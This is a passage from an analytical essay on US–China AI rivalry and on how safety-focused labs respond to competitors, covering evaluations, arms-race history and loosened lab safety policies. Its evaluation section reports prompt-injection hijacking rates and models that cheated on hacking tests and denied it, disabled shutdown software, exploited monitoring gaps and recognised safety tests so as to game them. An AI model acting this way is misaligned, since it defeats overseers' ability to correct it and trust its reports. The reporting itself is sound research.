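
The ranking changes with the hazard. In another of Gray Swan's tests, attackers hid malicious instructions in material an agent had to read. The Chinese financial site East Money (2026) reported that 15 different attacks gave a 94.3 percent chance of hijacking an Nvidia model and a 64.7 percent chance for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A Gemini 4 model had the lowest chance, 2.3 percent. On this evidence, whether a developer releases its weights may matter as much as its country.

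Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Testing by the British government's AI Security Institute gave less flattering results for the leading companies. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the institute had caught all five models it tested cheating on hacking tasks. Most of them did not admit it when asked.

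The American government produced one widely reported comparison of American and Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. GovConExec reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to fall for a hijacking attempt. DeepSeek's models also complied with 94 percent of malicious requests that used tricks to get past safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

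TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that the evaluators ran the model weights themselves, so the results leave out any protection that DeepSeek adds to its own service. That is a reasonable way to test a model anyone can download, but the evaluation was also one competitor measuring another. CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* traces the evaluation to President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted."

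Chinese testers have criticised DeepSeek too. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports a Chinese safety group's findings from October 2026. DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions, but it could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) followed a month later. DeepSeek commissioned this assessment and agreed the fee in advance, but could not revise or veto the findings. The July index, which DeepSeek failed, was published too early to include the assessment.

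Good results on safety tests might still not settle which side is more responsible. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never recognising a safety test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. This may be true, since a developer can hide a flaw that appears only in rare conditions, but the same is true of American models. Anyone who applies the warning only to a rival's models can dismiss every good result those models get.

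### When the rival was behind, and when it was cheating

Governments have acted on beliefs about dangerous rivals before, and some of those beliefs were correct. The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable at first, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942 the German army gave up control of the project because it did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. That June, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, settled for modest support of reactor research.

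The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build a bomb, formally began two months later. It cost about $2 billion, roughly a thousand times as much as the German work. Late in 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found German papers showing how little progress Germany had made.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from having the only bomb, and left once it was clear that Germany would not build one. Historians know of no other scientist who left for that reason. Many of his colleagues wanted to find out whether the bomb would work or hoped that it would end the war with Japan. The belief that Germany might build a bomb had helped to start the project, but by then the project no longer depended on it.

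The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a mistake about numbers. In August 1958, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 long-range nuclear missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence had lowered its estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. The true number was four, and the United States was well ahead.

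Nikita Khrushchev contributed to the American overestimate of Soviet missiles by boasting that Soviet factories turned them out like sausages, which hid the country's weakness. In August 1960, Air Force intelligence expected the Soviets to have 200 missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected 50. The Air Force stood to receive most of the American missiles built in response. The American build-up continued after the estimates were corrected, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in place.

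Suspicion of the Soviet biological weapons programme, by contrast, was justified. President Nixon ended the American programme to develop such weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a convention that banned them but provided for no inspections. Within about two years, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an organisation that developed biological weapons under cover of civilian medical research.

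In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first found this explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson and colleagues then traced the victims' movements and reported in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

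American officials were right about the programme but not about everything they suspected. In 1981 they accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons for attacks in Southeast Asia, partly on the evidence of yellow spots on leaves. Meselson and other scientists identified the spots as bee droppings.

People inside Biopreparat believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the United States had its own secret programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one.

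## How American and Chinese actors describe themselves and each other

American officials and AI companies usually say that democracies must lead in AI because an authoritarian government would misuse it. Chinese officials usually say that no country should dominate AI, and they accuse the United States of trying to. Each side describes itself as responsible and the other as dangerous, but they disagree about what the danger is.

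### The American argument

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race for "global dominance" and compares it with the space race. The White House expects whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It also promises to fund research on controlling AI, but presents winning as the way to keep Americans secure. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (February 2026), the director of the White House science office took a similar line, recalling that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to move the discussion of AI from safety to opportunity.

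American companies say more about why their country's lead would be good for the world. In a letter to the White House, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that AI built on democratic principles should prevail over authoritarian AI built under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). He listed three principles: free and fair competition, freedom for developers and users who follow common safety standards, and a ban on governments using AI to control their citizens or coerce other states, which would apply to the United States as well as China.

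Lehane also used the competition to argue for lighter regulation. He asked the federal government to override state laws on the safety of advanced models and replace them with a voluntary partnership. One of his reasons was that Chinese companies would find the state laws easier to ignore than American companies would. Earlier that year, he had told Fox News that the contest was "really like a zero-sum race". In a zero-sum game, one side's loss is always the other's gain, so the description leaves out accidents that would harm both.

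Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, makes the most detailed case for an American lead in AI. In one of its two scenarios for the year 2028, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying its models, so American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. Democracies write the rules for AI, Chinese companies have few customers outside a small group of autocracies, and Washington can use its lead to win Beijing's cooperation on AI and trade.

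In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese state compensates by deploying them faster in its economy, army and security services. Its hackers have got further into other countries' infrastructure, and cheap Chinese data centers have spread through poorer countries. To prevent this, Anthropic asks the American government to close gaps in the chip controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI.

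The main American argument has four steps:

1. Powerful AI will arrive soon and could give whoever leads a decisive advantage.
2. Democracies would use that advantage better than the CCP would.
3. China will keep developing AI whatever the United States does.
4. Democracies must therefore stay ahead, preferably by enough to leave time for safety.

### How strong the American argument is

In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic told the Commerce Department that the first nation to build powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". A year later, it warned that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and described a continuing contest instead, though it still expected a lead to compound. The two descriptions justify different amounts of risk, because a country that can recover from falling behind has less reason to cut corners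 than one that would lose permanently.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that nuclear weapons would protect a country whose rival had much better AI. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he suggested that such AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect missile launches. He conceded that this might not be feasible but thought the stakes too high to rely on deterrence. James Fearon considers this fear overstated.

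Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, answered a later essay in which Amodei made a similar claim about the danger of a Chinese lead. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in models would become military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would stop mattering. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to override all of these.

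The case for trusting democracies rests mainly on how governments would use AI. Amodei argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, that some people refuse, and that AI could do the work instead. China's government already uses AI for surveillance, including against the Uyghurs, so the fear has a basis. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, the former American official Feith (2026) contrasted constitutional systems that restrain power with authoritarian ones that concentrate it.

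AI could weaken the restraints that make democracies safer. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most worrying group, after the CCP and ahead of other autocracies and AI companies. With AI, a democratic government might also be able to repress people without many others' cooperation, and he says some democracies' safeguards are already eroding. He would therefore forbid democracies to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda. His preference for American leadership depends on those limits holding, which an American lead would not ensure.

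Repression at home is also different from aggression abroad. Amodei says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of Chinese AI. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others was presumably the United States. Thezvi supports the chip controls anyway, but thinks Amodei's adversarial framing makes a good outcome less likely.

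The American argument also concerns accidents. Anthropic expects that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing and would make governments reluctant to regulate. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this. Amodei hopes that denying China chips will slow it down and give democracies more time to build AI carefully. But Chinese models were still close behind at the end of 2026, so the situation was closer to the 2028 scenario that Anthropic wants to avoid.

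A Chinese official who read Anthropic's preferred version would see Chinese companies shut out of most markets and Washington with more power over Beijing. That is a reason to speed up, even for someone who shares Anthropic's fear of accidents. Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, recognised part of this problem in ChinaTalk's interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said that after the first Trump administration acted against the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, depending on American technology was a bad bet from China's point of view. He concluded that China would try to replace American chips whatever Washington did, so selling it more of them would not persuade it to show restraint.

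The policies in these documents would also hold back some of the companies' cheapest competitors. The documents are therefore weak evidence of what the companies would do if leading were unprofitable, though the argument may still be correct and sincere.

### The Chinese argument

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls. In it, the Chinese government said all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed forming ideological blocs to hold other countries back, and using technological monopolies or unilateral measures to disrupt the supply of AI technology. It also called for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have more say in setting the rules.

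In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan to win the AI race, Premier Li Qiang presented China's action plan for global cooperation on AI. Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The White House already aimed to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, so the organisation that China offered as evidence of its responsibility looked to Washington like an example of that influence.

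Chinese actors argue that AI should benefit every country, that the United States is using its control of chips to preserve its dominance, and that shared rules and open technology would be fairer and safer. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, Liang (2026) asks whether the leading powers can compete and cooperate without their rivalry turning into "domination or permanent confrontation".

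Statements by American officials give this argument some support. The White House itself used the phrase "global dominance", and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that Kratsios "totally" rejected global governance of AI in his February 2026 speech. A government that hears this has reason to doubt that American leadership would protect its interests, even if it trusts American engineers to keep their AI under control.

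But equality between governments does not protect citizens from their own government. If every social system has the same right to use AI, outsiders have less standing to object when a state uses it for surveillance. The Chinese initiative therefore addresses fears of American hegemony but not Amodei's fear of automated repression. Conversely, the White House plan offers countries outside America's alliances little protection from American power.

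China's commitment to openness may also be partly strategic. Open-weight models benefit countries that cannot build their own, but giving models away also helps a country with few advanced chips gain users. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes cheap, open, exportable AI as a Chinese route to dominance through adoption. The two countries' policies overlap here too, since the White House encourages American companies to release open-weight models.

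In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from openness and keeping their best models to themselves. But Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the change was not universal.

According to the think tank IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the leader of the Chinese delegation spoke about the 2023 initiative and the benefits of open source but did not mention China's proposed organisation. One speech is weak evidence that China had lost interest in it.

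### Different ideas of a safe model

American speakers often support their claim to greater responsibility with tests of Chinese models. In *Questions for the Record*, a set of written answers to a House committee, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) said that most American models had guardrails while Chinese models such as DeepSeek's often lacked basic ones. Anthropic had asked a DeepSeek model 24 expert-level biological weapons questions that specialists considered concerning. The model refused four of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

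This is a large difference, but the Claude models also failed to refuse about half the questions. Anthropic was testing a competitor. Clark also said DeepSeek's models were not capable enough to create materially new national security risks. The result supports his claim that DeepSeek took fewer precautions at the time, but it is weaker evidence of which company would be safer with a much more capable model.

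Anthropic later added that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. It acknowledged that more Chinese researchers were worried about AI than before. Like the Future of Life Institute's index, these figures exclude any testing that companies kept private.

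Chinese companies have also made safety promises. Zhipu joined OpenAI, Anthropic and others in signing international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments to test their models for dangers and be more open about safety. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell how well the companies have kept these promises.

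Chinese law also requires companies to assess the security of many public AI services and register them with the government. The same rules, in force since August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Clark reported DeepSeek's consistent bias in favour of the CCP as a defect, but a Chinese regulator might consider some of the same answers necessary for a safe release. Better testing could settle how often a model helps with weapons, but not whether political obedience makes it safer.

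### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The American argument depends heavily on what China would do if the United States slowed down. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes often hearing that the United States cannot slow down because China won't, sometimes from people who had just said they were not experts on China. Thompson put the question to a dozen people who study the country, and they disagreed.

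Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a way to improve many industries. China's main AI policy, "AI+", aims to combine the technology with manufacturing, science and other fields. In August 2025, the Chinese government set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China could meet these targets without building the world's most capable model.

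Sheehan nonetheless said that, for China's leaders, AI was "far and away the technology they care the most about". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress partly to Beijing's policy and partly to constraints on the industry. If a shortage of chips explains much of that focus, China might put more effort into frontier models once it has more chips.

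China's response to the American offer of better chips is hard to interpret. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025, but Feith reported that none had reached China by April 2026. He suggested that some officials in Beijing might want to make Chinese developers use Huawei's weaker chips. A government whose top priority was superintelligence would probably not accept that delay. But Feith also suggested that Chinese buyers might be waiting for better chips, or already getting access to them through smuggling and foreign data centers.

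The companies' ambitions are clearer. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript from May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Moonshot had the same goal and other Chinese companies had told investors they were working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Chorzempa called himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies took these goals more seriously than most people believed.

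A company can aim for AGI without expecting superintelligence soon afterwards. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) had the impression that Chinese companies were serious about AGI but not yet about superintelligence. At least one prominent company, Alibaba, is an exception. In September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence and presented a plan for reaching it. However, a speech is weaker evidence of seriousness than spending, and China still has far less AI computing power than the United States.

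In a passage that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to develop through robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans more often expect a sudden explosion of intelligence in software. Qian points out that each vision suits its country's existing strengths, since China has a strong robotics industry and the United States has more chips. As a result, each side may fail to recognise what the other is building.

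Chinese leaders hear warnings about superintelligence. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the journal did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. American leaders have also warned of disaster while continuing to build AI.

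Some Chinese companies appear to be racing towards AGI, and the government is campaigning to spread AI through the economy, so the claim that China will keep developing AI is well supported. The evidence does not show a state crash programme to reach superintelligence first, although such a programme could be secret. Beijing could also start one later, particularly if it concluded that Washington was about to gain a permanent advantage.

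Chorzempa says that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers, who can copy American work on alignment and security after others have done the hard part. If so, American progress also speeds up Chinese progress. At the current pace, Chinese developers would match today's best public American models about three months after American developers stopped completely. They would then have to make progress on their own, with far fewer chips and no new American safety work to copy.

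### Doubters and public opinion

Some doubters reject the idea of a race. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compare the American reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025 with the alarm over Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. They argue that asking who is winning has left more basic questions unasked. Sheehan takes an intermediate position. He told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries was real, but doubted that superintelligence would let China disable American nuclear forces and dominate the United States, an idea he said nuclear specialists had trouble accepting.

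In China, several leading scholars have spoken more openly about AI's extreme dangers than most officials have. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University joined Western scientists in urging companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. This would apply to Chinese companies as much as to American ones. Openly criticizing the Party's own use of AI is much riskier, so the rarity of such criticism is poor evidence that Chinese experts approve of that use.

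Chinese executives also contradict their government's account at times. Anthropic notes that Chinese officials and state media suggest that American chip controls are futile, while executives at leading developers complain that a shortage of chips is holding them back. An American official could underestimate the controls' effect by listening only to the government, or the resentment by listening only to the executives.

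The Chinese public seems more hopeful about AI than the American public. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of respondents in China and 39 percent in the United States said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than China's population as a whole. The question was about AI in general, so the answers do not show whether either public thinks AI would be safer in its own country's hands.

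## How safety-minded companies have responded to rivals

The belief that powerful AI is safer in one's own hands also divides American companies. Since 2010, people who distrusted an existing AI lab have repeatedly responded by founding another.

### A chain of new laboratories

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few companies were openly trying to build general AI. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, after agreeing to set up an ethics board and to keep the technology out of military use. The sale gave DeepMind much more money and computing power, and gave people who distrusted Google a reason to compete.

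In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI as a non-profit that December.

The OpenAI founders' emails show how closely they watched Google. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won.

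The founders were also suspicious of one another. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", but that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could let him become a dictator too. Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he told his former colleagues that OpenAI immediately needed billions of dollars a year to be a serious rival to Google. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

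Musk and OpenAI released these emails during a legal dispute, so each had reason to pick the ones that helped their case. The emails are still better evidence of motive than later interviews, because the founders wrote them while making the decisions.

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own, although people often describe the departure as a protest over safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a more ambitious reason. He thought a careful company could lower the risk from everyone's AI, including its competitors', and so leave the world safer than if the company did not exist.

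Musk also started another AI company, xAI, which he registered in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, he has said that if somebody is going to build AGI anyway, he might as well try to be first. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

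These founders added at least five companies to the race, but some sped it up more than others. DeepMind's victory over a champion Go player in 2016 drew money and talent into the field. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 how much a larger language model could do, and ChatGPT showed in 2022 how many people wanted one. Anthropic and xAI began after the basic method was public, so they probably sped up the race more by being well-funded competitors than by changing the direction of research. Safe Superintelligence put less direct pressure on the others because it had no products for them to match.

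Founding a safer company adds a competitor, but whether it lowers the overall risk is a separate question. Counting competitors does not answer it, because many of the same researchers would have worked on AI elsewhere, and Google had an unreleased chatbot before ChatGPT.

### Releases held back and hurried

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. In March 2023 it explained that it had held the model back because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it began offering Claude once the gap between the model and its public competitors had narrowed. This is unusually direct evidence that rivals influenced the company's decision to release a model.

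Anthropic's restraint may not have worked even while it lasted. *The New York Times* reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had put ChatGPT together in about two weeks, partly because some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. *The Atlantic* later reported that OpenAI's staff had heard Anthropic was developing one. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources. If they are right, OpenAI hurried because of a competitor that was deliberately waiting. Emery-Xu and colleagues' work on uncertainty would lead one to expect this kind of mistake.

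ChatGPT appeared on November 30, 2022. Within weeks, Google's managers had declared a "code red". *The New York Times* saw a company presentation about recalibrating how much risk Google would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Ethics Unwrapped notes that Microsoft called its own pace "frantic".

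That April, Bloomberg reported that Google's head of AI governance had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard was not ready. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who decided on a limited launch. Because these accounts conflict, it is unclear how much caution Google gave up. But the timing, the presentation and Nadella's boast are together strong evidence that competition brought the launch forward.

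OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the safety document it published with the model, OpenAI gave the danger of a race as one reason for spending months on testing. It had also asked forecasters how the launch might affect that danger. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would slow the race, but OpenAI did not wait the extra six months.

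OpenAI's testing periods seem to have shrunk. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week. OpenAI launched the model on May 13, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The company acknowledged that the launch was stressful but denied cutting corners. Jan Leike, a leader of its safety research who resigned the week of the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

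In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competition. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient, which could be part of the explanation, since a week of automated testing may cover more than a month of manual testing did in 2022.

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that a new competitor was invigorating and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but that was roughly on schedule, since Altman had said ten days before his post that the model was a couple of weeks away. The post strongly suggests that he wanted to respond to DeepSeek, but it is only weak evidence that OpenAI skipped any precaution to do so.

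Companies have sometimes withheld models despite competition. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls that worry misplaced in hindsight and says it led to OpenAI's strategy of releasing systems step by step so that society can adapt.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair software flaws before attackers used a similar model to find them. Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model for a time, although the announcement also advertised the model's strength. No public evidence shows that a rival caused the decision. However, competition limited how long the restriction could be useful, because any remaining flaws would be exposed once someone else released a comparable model.

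OpenAI faced a similar problem that summer. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the most dangerous level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. Publishing so quickly warned defenders and showed competitors how far OpenAI had got. By the end of November, Anthropic had gone further and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

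### Promises about a careful rival

Written policies are easier for outsiders to interpret and compare than hurried decisions, because companies have to state in advance how a rival's behaviour would change their own.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

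In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A developer that cared only about a safe outcome should be willing to make this promise. But OpenAI decides which rivals qualify, and a company that thinks itself the most responsible will seldom find another that does. The promise also offers nothing to rivals that OpenAI considers careless, which are the most likely to cut corners in a close race.

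OpenAI later cited its Charter's promise to step aside as evidence that its own incentives were good. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the promise, along with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to favour a good outcome. Altman did not repeat the promise in his principles of April 2026, though he anticipated periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June, so it had not clearly withdrawn the promise, but the omission is a good reason not to rely heavily on it.

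### Permission to relax

Later policies mostly deal with the opposite case, a rival that takes too few precautions. Three companies' policies show how the response to such a rival has changed: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers DeepMind, and successive versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, including the original (Anthropic, 2023) and the July revision (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

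| Policy | What the company may relax if others are less careful | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency | Consult governments and make the case publicly where possible |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards it requires in the same area of capability | Confirm and announce the change, add no meaningful risk overall, and stay more protective than the rival |
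| Anthropic, May 2025 | The safeguards it requires | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Google, April 2026 | Its estimate of the misuse risk that its own release adds, and the security it treats as adequate | Judge the remaining risk acceptable |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Any recommendation for the industry that goes beyond its own plans | Follow its own plans, and delay in two specified situations |

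Anthropic began with the strictest rule, promising in 2023 to pause whenever its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to make them safe. In a footnote, it said that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It made an exception for emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

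By May 2025, another footnote had reversed the principle. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI had adopted similar reasoning a month earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Fortune was right that the policy had loosened, but the rule only lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after a rival's release, not abandon them.

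The argument that a company adds little risk by relaxing its safeguards when a rival has none works well for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from an unprotected model, removing the safeguards from an equally capable one adds little. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each developer's AI could fail separately. Suppose a reckless developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a careful one has a 1 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the total is 10.9 percent. If the careful developer relaxes until its own risk is 5 percent, the total rises to 14.5 percent, so most of the 4 points it added to its own risk are added to the total.

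Google's framework partly reflects this distinction. Google considers other companies' weakly protected models when judging misuse, but its framework does not list them among the considerations for releasing a model that could automate AI research. OpenAI's clause covers all the dangers OpenAI tracks, including AI that improves itself, so the main limit on the clause is the requirement not to raise overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether that requirement is met.

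In all the categories it covers, Google may treat its protection of model weights against theft as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem, meaning that one company's precautions achieve much less if the rest do not take them, because a spy can steal an equally good model elsewhere. But if every company measured itself against the others, they could all judge their security adequate while being equally insecure.

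OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless rival keeps it from becoming the least protective developer, but it does not stop safeguards from weakening gradually across the industry. Suppose one company's safeguards block half of dangerous requests while everyone else's block 99 percent. A second company could lower its rate to 60 percent and still truthfully say that it was more protective than a competitor. A third could then cite two weakly protected competitors to justify lowering its own rate, and make the same claim.

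### Anthropic drops the pause

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy, removing the general promise to pause and separating what the company would do alone from what it believed the whole industry should do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

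Anthropic's written explanation for giving up its promise to pause shows the company basing policy on the belief that it is a responsible developer. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and careful ones could no longer do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore acted on how it expected rivals to behave, and did not identify one whose behaviour had already made the promise harmful.

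Competition was not the only reason. Anthropic (2026) found that its danger thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade other people, since a model could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge without clearly being dangerous. The highest level of security might be impossible without help from national security agencies. These problems would have existed even if every rival had been careful, though a company without rivals could have taken more time to solve them.

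Anthropic's new policy still contains two promises to delay, and both depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

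Neither promise covers a close race with a rival whose precautions are poor or unknown. The models predict the most danger in that situation, which is also the most likely one because the leading developers are so close together. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not promised to.

Anthropic's second promise takes effect only after all relevant rivals have shown that they are safe, whereas the conditional players in Han and colleagues' model start out safe. Such a promise could support restraint in a trust dilemma, but a single secretive competitor would keep it from applying.

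Critics disagreed about whether Anthropic's mistake was making the old promise or abandoning it. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes the view that the earlier policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Besides hurting Anthropic's reputation, the reversal means that a rival deciding whether to match its next promise has to allow for the chance that Anthropic will revise it when it becomes hard to keep.

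### Does good practice spread?

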